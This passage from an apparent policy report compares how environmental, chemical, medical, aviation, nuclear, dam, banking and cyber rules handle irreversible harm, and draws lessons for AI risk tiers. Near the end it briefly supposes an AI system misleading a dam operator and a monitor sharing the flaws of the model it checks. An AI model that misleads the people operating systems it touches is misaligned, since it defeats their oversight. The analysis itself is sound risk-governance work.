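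If a project needs an assessment, the developer writes a report that should cover permanent and temporary effects. The report must also cover the project's vulnerability to relevant major accidents and disasters, so a developer can't leave out a disaster merely because it is unlikely. The public then has at least 30 days to comment, and the authority reaches a reasoned conclusion. It must take all this into account, but it may still approve a project that would do permanent damage.

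A related European Union law, *Directive 2001/42/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2001), covers plans and programmes, such as a region's strategy for roads or waste. National authorities consider "the probability, duration, frequency and reversibility of the effects" when deciding whether certain plans need an assessment. The directive describes itself as procedural, and authorities must take the resulting report into account but do not have to follow it.

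The second directive has the advantage of applying earlier. A government can more easily move a planned motorway away from an ancient forest before it has bought land and signed contracts. Countries must also monitor a plan's effects so that they can spot unforeseen damage and take remedial action, though that would come too late for the forest.

Assessments under both directives may soon become faster. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a regulation to accelerate environmental assessments, partly because slow permits were holding up new power supply and grids, according to the European Parliament's *Speeding-up environmental assessments (Omnibus VIII on environmental legislation)*. A briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, *The EU’s proposal on accelerating environmental assessments*, says the regulation would cover assessments and screening under both directives, with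 special treatment for "strategic sectors". A parliamentary committee debated the draft in June 2026, Agence Europe reports in *MEPS seek to improve proposal on assessments required for granting permits*. Faster screening would leave less time to find out whether damage would be permanent, even if it doesn't weaken the reversibility criterion.

### Where permanence decided a case

An authority can cite several criteria without explaining how much each one counted, so it is hard to tell how often the reversibility entry changes a decision. The Habitats Directive, another EU law, is a clearer example of permanence deciding the outcome. Under Article 6(3), an authority may approve a project only after making sure that it won't damage the "integrity" of a protected site.

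In *Sweetman* (2013), the Court of Justice considered a planned bypass around Galway in Ireland. The road would have permanently destroyed about 1.5 of the site's roughly 270 hectares of limestone pavement, a rare habitat. The Irish planning board had accepted that the local damage was severe but thought the site as a whole would keep its integrity. A severity scale based on area would rate the loss of about half a per cent as small.

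The Court disagreed. It held that the lasting and irreparable loss of part of such a habitat damages the site's integrity if the habitat was the reason for protecting the site. The Advocate General, who advises the Court, had contrasted this with digging a trench for an underground pipeline, which need not damage the site's integrity if workers could repair the disturbance.

Recoverability was nearly a separate test here, because it determined which duty applied. The ruling didn't ban the road outright, since a government can still approve a damaging project if it has no alternative, shows an overriding public interest and compensates for the damage. The conditions are tighter for the rarest habitats. The case concerned a near-certain loss, so it is less informative about improbable ones. But the main rule still helps when nobody can estimate the odds, because it requires an authority to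 resolve reasonable scientific doubt before approving a project.

### "Irreversible and irretrievable commitments"

The US National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), in force since 1970, requires federal agencies to write a detailed statement before taking major actions that would significantly affect the environment. The statement must cover "any irreversible and irretrievable commitments of Federal resources", according to the text reproduced by the NRC, the US nuclear regulator. Congress added the word "Federal" in 2023. The older version, in govinfo's *Title 42*, referred only to "resources". An agency could now argue that the loss of a privately owned wetland isn't such a commitment, although it must still describe the loss among the action's foreseeable effects.

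The clause doesn't depend on probability, but it suits planned losses better than accidents. An agency approving a power station can list the fuel the station will burn and the concrete that nobody will recover. A 1 in 100,000 chance of poisoning a river is not obviously a "commitment", so an agency could complete this part of the statement in a paragraph without mentioning the worst possible outcome.

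NEPA also lets an agency approve a project whatever harm its review finds. The Congressional Research Service's *H.R. 4776, Standardizing Permitting and Expediting Economic Development Act (SPEED Act)* describes NEPA as a procedural framework in which completing a review doesn't by itself grant or deny approval. In *Robertson v. Methow Valley* (1989), a case about a proposed ski resort in Washington State, the Supreme Court said that NEPA would have let the Forest Service allow the resort after a proper review, even if the area lost its entire herd of mule deer as a result.

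The same words have had more influence on when an agency must do its review. In *Conner v. Burford* (1988), a federal appeals court considered oil and gas leases in two Montana forests. Some leases banned any use of the surface without further approval, so the government could still refuse drilling. Others let the government regulate drilling but not forbid it altogether. The court held that selling the second kind was an irretrievable commitment and that it required a full impact statement first. The court also barred work that would disturb the surface until the agencies had complied.

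This use of irreversibility is close to the economists' case for keeping a choice open. The court asked whether the government would still be able to say no once it knew more, and the court didn't need to know how likely a damaging oil spill was to answer that.

NEPA has since weakened. In May 2025 the Supreme Court ruled in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition* that judges should defer heavily to agencies' judgements about what a review should cover. The White House's Council on Environmental Quality also rescinded its government-wide NEPA regulations that year, leaving agencies to rely on their own procedures.

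A larger change came on 3 December 2026, when the President signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 2347 Signed into Law* (2026). The clause on irreversible commitments probably survived. The Congressional Research Service's summary of the Senate bill as introduced, *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA) of 2026* (2026), describes mainly changes of terminology in the section containing that clause. The later amendments to the bill's NEPA provisions listed by Democrats on the Senate Energy and Natural Resources and Environment and Public Works committees mostly concern definitions, procedures and courts.

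The clause may nevertheless apply less often and matter less when it does. The Senate bill expanded the list of actions that need no review, let some state and tribal reviews replace federal ones, and stated that NEPA doesn't mandate a particular outcome. In *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026*, a memo critical of the bill, Bookbinder (2026) argued that such changes would make NEPA review "largely meaningless" and that new limits on lawsuits would make the rest unenforceable.

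Bookbinder also objected that the October text, as he read it, would never let the government make a project's federal permits more protective, whatever happened afterwards. If the enacted version works the same way, it makes the permit hard to reverse. An agency that discovered in year five that a mine was slowly ruining an aquifer might have no legal power to tighten the mine's limits, even if the damage was still avoidable.

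### Chemicals that burn and chemicals that irritate

Chemical labels use irreversibility much more directly. The UN's Globally Harmonized System sets common criteria for classifying chemicals, which countries adopt in their own laws. In the EU, companies that make, import or mix a chemical usually classify it themselves, but the EU sets binding classifications for some substances.

The system defines skin corrosion as "the production of irreversible damage to the skin" and skin irritation as the production of reversible damage. It makes a similar distinction for eyes.

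| | Category 1 | Category 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Skin | Corrosion: tissue dies through the outer layer and into the layer below | Irritation |
| Eyes | Serious damage that does not fully heal within the observation period, normally 21 days | Irritation that fully heals within 21 days |
| Signal word on the label | Danger | Warning |
| Symbol | Corrosion | Exclamation mark |

Chemicals are classed as corrosive or irritating to skin according to whether the skin can recover. In the EU, classing a consumer product as corrosive to skin automatically means it must have a child-resistant cap, but skin irritation alone doesn't trigger that requirement.

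Chemical classification takes a severity-first approach, so a low chance of contact doesn't move a corrosive liquid into the milder irritant class. Drain cleaner is corrosive whether it stands open on a kitchen floor or sits in a locked cupboard, because the classification depends on what the liquid does to skin on contact. Employers consider the chance of exposure afterwards, when they decide who needs gloves and where to store the bottle.

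The 21-day limit for eyes shows how regulators can make "irreversible" measurable. An injury that would have healed on day 25 may count as serious damage even though it is not strictly irreversible, but two laboratories can apply the rule and get the same answer. A sufficiently severe early reaction can also put a chemical in Category 1 without a three-week wait.

Regulators could draw this line because they can observe skin and eyes, and a few weeks are enough to distinguish most burns from most rashes. But the system's classes for damage to particular organs cover significant effects whether or not they are reversible. The line for skin is also imperfect, since inflammation that lasts to the end of a 14-day test can still count as irritation if the tissue hasn't died.

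### Substances that nobody can call back

A warning label can help a chemical's user, but it does little once the chemical has spread through rivers and soil. REACH, the EU's main chemicals law, therefore singles out substances that are "very persistent and very bioaccumulative", meaning that they break down slowly and build up in living things.

Under Annex XIII, a substance is very persistent if its half-life, the time it takes for half of it to break down, exceeds 60 days in water or 180 days in soil or sediment. It is very bioaccumulative if its concentration in aquatic species exceeds 5,000 times its concentration in the surrounding water. Regulators don't have to show that the substance is toxic or estimate the probability of harm.

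REACH can regulate a substance because its release would be hard to undo, without waiting for evidence of harm. The reasoning is that long-term effects are too hard to predict and that concentrations may not fall for a long time after emissions stop. By the time scientists discovered a harmful effect, the substance could be widespread.

The process has several steps:

- a national authority, or the European Chemicals Agency at the Commission's request, proposes a substance as one of "very high concern";
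- the agency adds it to a public list of candidates, after its committee of national experts agrees or, if they can't, after the Commission decides;
- the Commission may later move it to a second list, after which companies need authorisation to use it beyond a set date.

The last step is the strictest. For many other dangerous substances, a company can get authorisation by showing that it adequately controls the risk. For very persistent, very bioaccumulative substances, it must instead show that the benefits to society outweigh the risk and that no suitable alternative exists, so claiming that leaks are extremely unlikely is not enough by itself.

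Musk xylene, a synthetic fragrance, was one of the first substances on the authorisation list. The EU listed it because it persists and accumulates, and companies have needed authorisation to use it since August 2014.

REACH's treatment of persistence comes close to a separate test for irreversibility. A regulator judges persistence separately from probability, and the result changes what a company has to prove. But these rules apply only when persistence occurs together with accumulation, toxicity or a comparable concern, so a substance such as sand does not count as dangerous under REACH just because it lasts.

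The limits describe slow recovery rather than permanence. A year after a single release, about 1.5 per cent of a substance with a 60-day half-life in water is left, compared with about a quarter of one with a 180-day half-life in soil. The concern is greater when releases continue. If a factory releases the same amount every day and the half-life is 60 days, the quantity in the water levels off at about 87 days' worth of releases. With a half-life of 60 years, it would keep rising towards 87 years' worth, and after a ban it would take 60 years to fall by half.

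Both substances would be "very persistent", so the class covers problems that fade within a year as well as problems that last longer than a generation. Regulators can consider this difference when they decide which substances to restrict first.

### Medical software and the word "may"

Rule 11 of the EU's Medical Device Regulation classifies software by the harm its errors might do. Software that provides information for diagnosis or treatment decisions is in class IIa by default. If those decisions may cause "a serious deterioration of a person's state of health or a surgical intervention", it is in class IIb. If they may cause "death or an irreversible deterioration of a person's state of health", it is in class III, the highest.

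Manufacturers classify their own products. A notified body, an independent organisation that checks products for compliance, reviews the classification, and national authorities settle disputes between the manufacturer and the notified body. The notified body examines the technical documentation of every class III device, but for class IIa and most class IIb software it can check a sample instead. Manufacturers of class III devices must also publish a summary of each device's safety and clinical performance.

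As written, the rule moves software from class IIb to class III if the harm it may cause is irreversible, and it sets no minimum probability for that harm. Almost any diagnostic tool may cause a death if it misses a serious illness, so a literal reading would put most diagnostic tools in class III, the top class. The rule therefore needs some limit other than probability.

Guidance from the EU's Medical Device Coordination Group bases the risk class of medical software on how serious the patient's situation is and how strongly the software's output drives the decision. Software that analyses brain scans to decide on treatment for acute stroke is class III. Software that only informs a doctor's decision may be in a lower class, even when the patient is critically ill.

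The guidance draws on an international framework that gives irreversibility less weight than Rule 11 does. Under that framework, a situation is "critical" when a quick, accurate diagnosis is vital to avoid death, long-term disability or other serious deterioration, but only "serious" when timely treatment is important to reduce long-term irreversible consequences. Software that screens for glaucoma, a disease that slowly destroys sight, could belong in class III under the wording of Rule 11, because a missed case may lead to irreversible blindness. Under the guidance, a manufacturer could argue for class IIb or even IIa, because the patient isn't in a critical condition.

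In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a broad revision of the Regulation, including a new Rule 11 intended to put less software in the higher classes. The proposal becomes law only if the Parliament and the Council agree. For most low-risk apps, the change would probably save money and do little harm to patients. The glaucoma example is a better test of any new wording, because slow, permanent harm is easy to overlook when the software's class depends on how urgent the patient's condition is.

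Rule 11 affects how software is classified under the AI Act less than its wording suggests. Software in class IIa already needs an outside assessment, which triggers the Act's product route to the high-risk class, so moving it up to class III doesn't change its AI Act tier.

### Reversible harm or a remote chance of death

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts recalls of drugs, devices and other products into three classes. Its regulations define them as follows:

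| Class | Definition, shortened |
|---|---|
| I | A reasonable probability of serious health consequences or death |
| II | Possible "temporary or medically reversible" health consequences, *or* only a remote probability of serious ones |
| III | Unlikely to cause any health consequences |

FDA scientists evaluate the hazard and the agency assigns the class, often after the company has begun its recall. The class influences how widely the company must spread the warning, whether the public hears about it and how thoroughly someone checks that the products are gone. The recall strategy also depends on other factors, such as how much of the product remains unused.

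A recall can be Class II either because the harm is reversible or because serious harm is unlikely. The class therefore covers both a batch of skin cream that gives many users a rash for three days and a heart device whose battery has a remote chance of failing and killing the patient. A hospital can't tell from the class alone whether a recall involves a common, temporary harm or a rare death.

Reversibility affects a product's class in this scheme only when the harm is reasonably likely. If the cream caused a permanent, disabling injury instead of a rash, it would move to Class I. The device's class is the same whether the unlikely harm is death or a serious illness from which patients fully recover.

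A chance of harm that is remote for each patient may not be remote across 100,000 implanted devices, so it also matters whose probability "remote" describes. The FDA's evaluators can consider how many people are exposed, but the definition doesn't tell them to classify by the probability across the whole group.

The combined class is defensible for organising a recall, because both situations need prompt action without a national alarm, and a fourth class might confuse the public more than it helped doctors. It works less well for deciding what safeguards a product needs before sale. Buyers of the product that causes a rash need a refund and a better formula, while the battery has to be designed to fail safely.

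The FDA separates the two more clearly in its rules for reporting injuries from devices. These rules count permanent impairment of the body as a "serious injury" and define it as irreversible damage, "excluding trivial impairment or damage". Because of that exclusion, lost hearing counts but a tiny scar doesn't. Manufacturers must generally report a serious injury within 30 days of learning that their device may have contributed to it.

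### Matching a strategy to a risk's profile

Andreas Klinke and Ortwin Renn proposed a more systematic scheme in *A New Approach to Risk Evaluation and Management* (2002), building on work for the German government's advisory council on global change. They thought that probability and damage were not enough to choose a policy, so they added criteria including uncertainty, how widely the damage spreads ("ubiquity"), how long it lasts ("persistency"), whether people can restore the earlier state ("reversibility"), the delay before the damage appears, and how far it mobilises the public.

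Klinke and Renn's method considers reversibility at two points. The first is when they separate "normal" risks from the rest. A normal risk has little uncertainty, limited potential for catastrophe, and damage that is largely reversible and neither lasting nor widespread. For these risks, it is enough to multiply probability by damage and compare the result with the benefits. A risk of irreversible harm is not normal in this sense, even if its expected damage is small.

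The remaining risks fall into six classes with names from Greek mythology.

| Class | Typical profile | Example | Main strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sword of Damocles | Low probability, very high damage | Large chemical plants | Risk-based |
| Cyclops | Unknown probability, high damage | Earthquakes | Risk-based |
| Pythia | Unknown probability and damage | Sudden climate shifts | Precautionary |
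| Pandora's box | Unknown probability and damage, but widespread, lasting and irreversible effects | Persistent organic pollutants | Precautionary |
| Cassandra | High probability and damage, but a long delay | Loss of biodiversity | Discussion-based |
| Medusa | Low probability and damage, but high public concern | Electromagnetic fields | Discussion-based |

Under these strategies, authorities facing a sword of Damocles should reduce the potential for disaster and prepare for an emergency. For Pandora's box, they should look for substitutes and contain the substance before there is proof of harm, roughly as REACH treats very persistent chemicals. For Cassandra and Medusa, they need to build trust and, in Cassandra's case, persuade people to care about damage that may not appear for decades.

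This is more informative than a single score, because two risks with equal expected harm can call for different actions. It also separates rare harms from reversible ones, which the FDA groups together, so the rash could be a normal risk while the fatal battery fault would need a closer look.

Irreversibility affects the choice among the six classes less than the list of criteria suggests. It helps define only one class, Pandora's box, where the odds are unknown. System B from the earlier example, with a known 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of a permanent €10 billion loss, resembles the sword of Damocles class. If engineers found a way to repair that loss within a year, System B would keep the same profile and recommended strategy, because its probability and damage would be unchanged. An assessor would have to notice the change in the separate reversibility rating and decide how to respond.

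The classes can also overlap, and Klinke and Renn assign risks to them by judgement rather than numerical limits. A persistent pollutant with delayed effects has features of both Pandora's box and Cassandra, and the choice affects whether the authorities begin by restricting the substance or by building public support. Two careful agencies could reasonably disagree, but each would still have to record how lasting and how reversible it thought the damage was.

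## How do aviation, nuclear, dam and bank rules treat rare, lasting failures?

Regulators of aircraft, nuclear plants, dams and large banks deal with disasters too rare and too severe to learn about by trial and error. Few of their rules depend on whether the damage can be undone. The rules mostly prevent a severe failure from being accepted just because it is unlikely, which protects against both permanent and reversible disasters. Recovery matters more directly in plans for failing banks, in some scales for rating cyber incidents and in a US defence standard that separates reversible from irreversible environmental damage.

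### One in a billion, and never from a single failure

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies the systems of large passenger aircraft under section 25.1309 of its regulations. Manufacturers sort possible failures by severity, and the more severe a failure is, the less likely it must be. The table gives the figures from *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the FAA's guidance on that rule.

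| Class | Typical effects, shortened | Highest tolerated probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possible injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

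The limit of one in a billion flight hours for each catastrophic failure goes back to the 1960s, when British regulators were certifying Concorde. They estimated that severe accidents happened about once in a million flight hours and that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. They therefore wanted system failures to cause fewer than one such accident in 10 million hours. Checking the combined probability of every failure was impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 possible catastrophic failures and gave each an equal share of the total.

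Even so, a fleet that flew 100 million hours would be expected to have ten catastrophic accidents if all 100 failures were exactly at the limit. The FAA stresses that its figures are not accident targets, and that meeting them is not enough if experience shows that a failure can happen.

The second part of the rule requires that no single failure cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. Engineers must assume that any one component can fail during any flight. The FAA allows narrow exceptions, for example when physics makes a theoretical failure wholly implausible.

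This ban also makes the one-in-a-billion limit easier to check. By the rule of three, a manufacturer would need 3 billion hours without a failure to show from experience alone that one control channel met the limit. It would need only 300,000 such hours to show that a channel fails less than once in 100,000 hours. If two such channels fail independently, the chance of losing both in the same hour is 1 in 10 billion. But if 1 per cent of failures disable both channels at once, the chance rises to 1 in 10 million, a hundred times the limit. The FAA therefore treats several failures as one unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent.

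A backup also gives little protection if it has already failed unnoticed. FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), the rule that last revised section 25.1309, added limits on hidden failures. Manufacturers must eliminate these failures where practical. Where that is impractical, one accepted approach is to keep the chance that a hidden failure is present below 1 in 1,000. A backup that fails once in 100,000 hours would then need a check every 100 hours, and the part it protects could fail no more than about once in a million hours.

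None of the severity classes depends on whether the harm is reversible. Catastrophic failures are irreversible because they kill people, but the class is defined by deaths and does not distinguish permanent injuries from temporary ones.

### How a wrong severity class defeated the scheme

The Boeing 737 MAX shows how much depends on the first step, choosing the severity class. Boeing had added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated it was too high relative to the airflow. Wrong sensor readings activated MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 189 and 157 people.

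Boeing classed unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", two classes below catastrophic. According to the NTSB, the US accident investigator, this classification depended on Boeing's assumption that pilots would quickly recognise the problem and counter it.

Boeing tested the claim in a simulator, where pilots faced the nose-down movement that MCAS could cause. But the tests left out the faulty sensor reading, which on the real flights also set off several other warnings, so the pilots had to work out which problem to deal with first. NTSB chairman Sumwalt told US senators in his testimony, *Aviation Safety and the Future of Boeing’s 737 MAX* (2019), that the pilots' responses did not match Boeing's assumptions. On the Lion Air flight just before the first crash, the crew had regained control after similar warnings, so recovery was possible but not reliable.

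The class determined how much protection the rule required. For a fleet flying a million hours a year, the limit for major failures allows about ten a year, while the limit for catastrophic ones allows one in a thousand years. The ban on single failures did not apply to MCAS either. HeraldNet reported that one of the aircraft's two sensors alone could trigger MCAS, whereas the version on an Air Force tanker compared readings from both. Boeing replied that the two systems had little in common except the name.

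MCAS had also changed during development, from "a relatively benign system to a much more aggressive one", according to JATR (2019), an international review of the certification. Boeing repeated its hazard assessment after extending MCAS in 2016 but kept the same hazard class. The FAA later listed reliance on a single sensor as the first safety issue to correct, in a passage reproduced by the Senate Commerce Committee, and Boeing's redesign removed that reliance.

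An AI provider makes the same kind of assumption Boeing did if it rates a harm as mild because a human overseer can reverse the system's output. The Boeing case suggests testing that assumption under the alarms, distractions and time pressure the overseer would face.

### What does it take to "practically eliminate" an accident?

Designers of new nuclear plants have to "practically eliminate" any sequence of events that could lead to an early or large release of radioactive material. In its guide to this requirement, IAEA, the International Atomic Energy Agency, defines both kinds of release by whether people could still respond effectively:

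- in an early release, people outside the plant need protection, but the measures are unlikely to work fully in time;
- in a large release, measures limited to a certain area and period are not enough to protect people and the environment.

This resembles OpenAI's "instantaneous or irremediable" criterion. The definition of a large release also partly accounts for duration, because measures that must continue indefinitely are not limited in time.

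Designers can eliminate an accident sequence in two ways. The preferred way is to show that the laws of nature make it impossible, without relying on pumps, valves or operators. This works only in a few cases. In the others, designers can show "with a high level of confidence" that the sequence is extremely unlikely. They may not ignore a type of accident just because its probability is low. If they use probabilities, they have to add up the contributions of all the sequences and compare the sum with any target for such releases.

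People disagree about whether the second option requires much more than calculating a probability below some limit. Under the IAEA guide, a designer who meets a probability target must still do further engineering analysis and add reasonably practicable safeguards. A plant needs equipment to protect its containment building from a melted core, for example, even if a core melt is very unlikely.

The guide sets no numerical limits on the probability or size of a release. Some countries define an early release by how quickly people near a particular site could take protective action, while others set targets for accident frequency. The same design could therefore satisfy one regulator and not another. The word "elimination" suggests more certainty than the method can provide, and the guide still requires emergency plans for releases that designers have practically eliminated.

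After the 2011 Fukushima accident, Switzerland proposed amending the Convention on Nuclear Safety to require new plants to prevent releases that cause long-term contamination outside the site. The United States and others opposed an amendment, and in 2015 the parties adopted the non-binding Vienna Declaration instead. The declaration aims to avoid releases large enough to require long-term protective measures, so it gives the duration of harm more prominence than most AI rules do.

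Nuclear and aviation rules also differ on single failures. A large pressure vessel in a reactor can't have a backup that takes over if it bursts. The IAEA guide accepts such a component if the designer and operator can show high quality throughout its life, from design and manufacture to regular inspection. This depends on knowing how steel ages and cracks, and on finding defects before they cause a rupture.

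The tsunami at Fukushima was far higher than the plant's design allowed for, and it disabled the power supplies for reactor cooling. The accident shows the danger of relying on an estimate of the worst natural hazard, but not whether practical elimination works, because the plant was much older than that requirement. If designers cannot confidently estimate how often an extreme flood or earthquake will occur, the IAEA guide now advises them to add a safety margin instead of assigning it a frequency. The guide also covers portable power and cooling equipment, which could restore lost functions before an accident worsens.

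### Classes based only on consequences

US dam regulators avoid the problem of estimating tiny probabilities by classifying dams according to what would happen if they failed. The Federal Emergency Management Agency's guidelines have three hazard classes:

| Hazard class | Expected consequences of failure |
|---|---|
| Low | No deaths, and little economic or environmental damage |
| Significant | No deaths, but economic loss, environmental damage or disruption of essential services |
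| High | At least one death |

A dam's hazard class depends on what lies downstream, not on the dam's condition. Even a new, well-built dam is high-hazard if it sits above a town, and a dam can move up a class because someone has built houses below it. Regulators assess condition separately and can use both results to decide which dams to inspect or repair first.

The dam hazard classification takes a purely severity-first approach, like the US security categories for information systems, and accounts for permanence only through deaths. If nobody would die, a dam whose failure would flood farmland for a season can get the same "significant" rating as one whose failure would wipe out the only population of a fish species.

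A dam's hazard class reflects the danger to people downstream if it fails, but someone still has to find the dam's weaknesses and pay to fix them. Michigan's Edenville Dam was correctly classed as high-hazard. Federal regulators revoked its power licence in 2018 because its spillways could pass only about half of the largest flood thought possible there. Oversight then moved to the state, which had a less demanding flood standard. The dam failed in May 2020, and about 10,000 people had to leave their homes. Independent investigators later concluded that loose soil in the embankment had suddenly lost its strength before the water reached the top.

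Bank regulators also measure the consequences of failure without considering its probability. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, scores large banks on how much their failure would damage the world economy. The committee's *Global systemically important banks* gives equal weight to five categories: size, activity across borders, connections with other financial firms, how hard services would be to replace, and complexity. A bank's score in each category is roughly its share of the total for a sample of large banks, in hundredths of a per cent, so a bank with 3 per cent of the total in every category would score 300.

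Banks that score at least 130 generally go on the list of global systemically important banks, which is divided into "buckets" 100 points wide. Banks in the first bucket need extra capital worth 1 per cent of their risk-weighted assets, and the requirement rises with each bucket. The bank that scored 300 would be in the second bucket, where the requirement is 1.5 per cent. Extra capital makes a failure less likely, so the banks whose failure would do the most damage have to be the safest.

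第一财经's *2026全球系统重要性银行名单公布* (2026), a Chinese news report on the list of global systemically important banks published in November 2026, counts 29 banks. JPMorgan Chase was alone in the fourth bucket, and the fifth was empty. BNP Paribas moved up a bucket and the Japanese bank MUFG moved down. Complexity had the largest effect on changes in scores.

Under the Basel Committee's rules, supervisors who adjust a bank's score cannot consider the quality of a country's arrangements for handling a failed bank. Two otherwise identical banks therefore get the same bucket even if authorities could wind up only one of them smoothly. But two of the scoring categories do reflect how difficult recovery would be. One covers complexity, partly because complex banks take longer and cost more to wind up, and the other covers services that are hard to replace. National supervisors can separately demand more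 capital from a bank without a credible recovery plan.

The scores can miss dangerous banks. Three US banks that were not on the list, Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank and First Republic, failed in 2023. The Financial Stability Board, an international body of regulators and central banks, concluded in its review *2023 Bank Failures* (2023) that such banks can still threaten the financial system when they fail. Credit Suisse was on the list but in the lowest bucket, and its growing troubles did not move it higher because the score excludes the likelihood of failure.

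### A recovery plan that nobody used

Since the 2008 financial crisis, regulators have also required the largest banks to prepare for their own failure. A resolution plan sets out how authorities could keep a failing bank's essential services running while its owners and creditors bear the losses. The main tool is "bail-in", in which authorities cancel some of the bank's debts or turn them into shares. This restores the bank's capital without taxpayers' money but does not reverse investors' losses.

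Unlike the other methods here, a resolution plan assumes that prevention has failed. It can therefore help even if the authorities misjudged the probability of failure, as long as the plan works when needed.

The first large test came in March 2023, when customers were rapidly withdrawing money from Credit Suisse. The Swiss authorities had a resolution plan but instead arranged a takeover by UBS, a larger Swiss bank. They supported the sale with public guarantees and wiped out about 16 billion francs of one kind of Credit Suisse bond.

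The FSB (2023) concluded that resolution had been an "executable alternative" to the takeover of Credit Suisse and that the international framework remained sound. BusinessLIVE's *Switzerland was right to back Credit Suisse rescue plan, report notes* (2023) reported that the review defended the Swiss decision but exposed shortcomings in that framework. According to GRIP's *How recent bank failures provide lessons for crisis management*, the resolution plan would have spread losses across more creditors and required less public support. The authorities judged the takeover less disruptive.

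The episode shows that officials may not trust an untried plan in an emergency, especially if they have an alternative they understand better. It doesn't show that the plan would have failed. The takeover also required another bank that was large enough and willing to buy, which no rule can guarantee.

The FSB (2023) then planned more work on emergency public funding, cross-border bail-in and how authorities should respond to very fast withdrawals. A score for the bank's size would not reveal these practical obstacles to recovery. The work was still going on three years later, as the FSB's *Press Releases* describe plans for 2026 to make resolution frameworks operational.

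### Grading recovery after a cyberattack

Cybersecurity guidance has graded recoverability on its own scale. In 2012, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published revision 2 of its guide to handling security incidents, SP 800-61. It rated an incident's effect on services, its effect on information and the effort needed to recover. The recovery scale had four grades:

- *regular*, if staff can predict the recovery time and have the resources they need;
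- *supplemented*, if the time is predictable but staff need more resources;
- *extended*, if the time is unpredictable and they may need outside help;
- *not recoverable*, if recovery is impossible, for example because attackers have published secret data.

These grades describe recovery better than the labels "reversible" and "irreversible" because they also cover resources and how predictable the work is. A hospital that can restore its records in two days would get a different grade from one that can't predict how long restoration will take, even if neither loss turned out to be permanent.

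However, the scale helps people allocate effort after an attack, so "not recoverable" does not always mean "most urgent". The NIST guide notes that it may not make sense to spend limited resources on a long response to an incident nobody can reverse, except to prevent a repeat. This is sensible for a response team, but a rule about prevention should put irreversible incidents first. An AI law that used the scale would therefore need to change what follows from each grade.

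In April 2025, NIST replaced revision 2 with revision 3, which organises its advice around the agency's general Cybersecurity Framework and leaves out the old recovery scale. The US national incident scoring system has a similar recoverability category, but only as one part of its weighted average.

### Permanence in the top severity class

The US Department of Defense uses MIL-STD-882E, published in 2012, to manage the safety risks of weapons and other equipment. The standard rates significant environmental damage as "catastrophic", its top severity category, if the damage is irreversible, and as "critical", one category lower, if it is reversible.

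The standard then combines severity with probability on a risk matrix. The table shows the resulting risk levels for the two kinds of damage.

| Probability over the item's life | Irreversible significant damage | Reversible significant damage |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High |
| Probable | High | High |
| Occasional | High | Serious |
| Remote | Serious | Medium |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium |

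Whether damage is reversible changes the risk level in only two of the five rows. This can matter, because accepting a serious risk takes a more senior official than accepting a medium one. In the lowest row, which covers harms with a chance below one in a million in the standard's example figures, permanent damage gets the same level as damage that people can repair.

The severity categories can also fail to separate permanent harm from repairable harm, because any one of several harms is enough for the top category, "catastrophic". A death qualifies, and so does a loss of at least $10 million. System B, for example, has a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of a permanent €10 billion loss, or about 3 in 10,000 over 30 years. That chance is "remote", so the risk is "serious". The risk would still be "serious" if engineers could repair the damage for €10 billion, because the repair cost alone would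 keep it in the catastrophic category.

The class boundary therefore matters most for environmental damage that kills nobody and has a low monetary cost, such as the loss of a rare insect's habitat. Such damage would fall below the California and New York thresholds for AI catastrophes.

### What these methods need to know

Aviation's probability limits depend most on past experience. An engineer can estimate a pump's failure rate from thousands of similar pumps that have run for years under similar conditions. AI developers may replace a model after a few months, before it has such a record, and users may give the new one tasks that nobody tested.

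The FAA already faces part of this problem with ordinary software, and accepts that engineers can't test every state of a complex, highly integrated system. Its guidance lets them instead use "development assurance", a disciplined process for finding and correcting mistakes in requirements, design and programming, with stricter work for more severe failures. Engineers then don't have to make up a failure rate, but the process works best when they can state in advance what the software should do and trace each requirement to the code. They can't trace the behaviour of a large neural network in the same way.

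For new systems without adequate data, the FAA advises building extra caution into the analysis or the design. After collecting data in service, manufacturers can relax some of these precautions, for example by allowing more time between checks. An AI regulator could not rely on such data if each update substantially changed the system.

Regulators can apply the ban on single failures without knowing a failure rate, but it works only if the backups fail independently. An aircraft designer can run two cables through different parts of the fuselage so that damage in one place doesn't cut both. But two AI models may make the same mistake because they learned from similar data, and a monitor built on the same model as the system it checks may miss the errors it is supposed to catch.

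Practical elimination can carry over to AI where a physical limit prevents the harm. An AI system with no connection to a dam's gates can't open them directly, though it might still mislead an operator who can. It is harder to show that a connected system is extremely unlikely to open the gates. Nuclear engineers base such arguments on decades of research into a fairly small set of reactor designs, and the IAEA warns that parts of its guide may not fit innovative designs.

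Classes based on consequences are easier to apply to AI because they need no failure record, but they do need a reasonably stable picture of what a failure could affect. A dam can flood only the land below it, which engineers can map. A bank reports its debts and trades every year. But a customer can connect a general-purpose model that writes emails to new tools that control factory equipment, so the worst consequences of a failure may change without the developer knowing.

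MIL-STD-882E rates software by how severe a failure could be and how much control the program has. It doesn't use the probability of failure, so it can be applied to software whose failure rate nobody knows. Software that acts on its own, leaving people no time to step in, gets the strictest development and testing requirements if its failure could be either catastrophic or critical. If people do have time to step in, the strictest requirements apply only when the failure could be catastrophic, so software that could do irreversible environmental damage needs more rigorous work than software that could do equally significant but reversible damage.

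## How could AI rules score recoverability separately?

Methods for rating recoverability separately from probability already exist in human-rights policy and for the actions of AI agents. A regulator could use parts of them to set the risk tier of a whole AI system. The main difficulty would be checking companies' claims that a harm is recoverable, because companies could get a lower tier by making them.

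### Scale, scope and remedy

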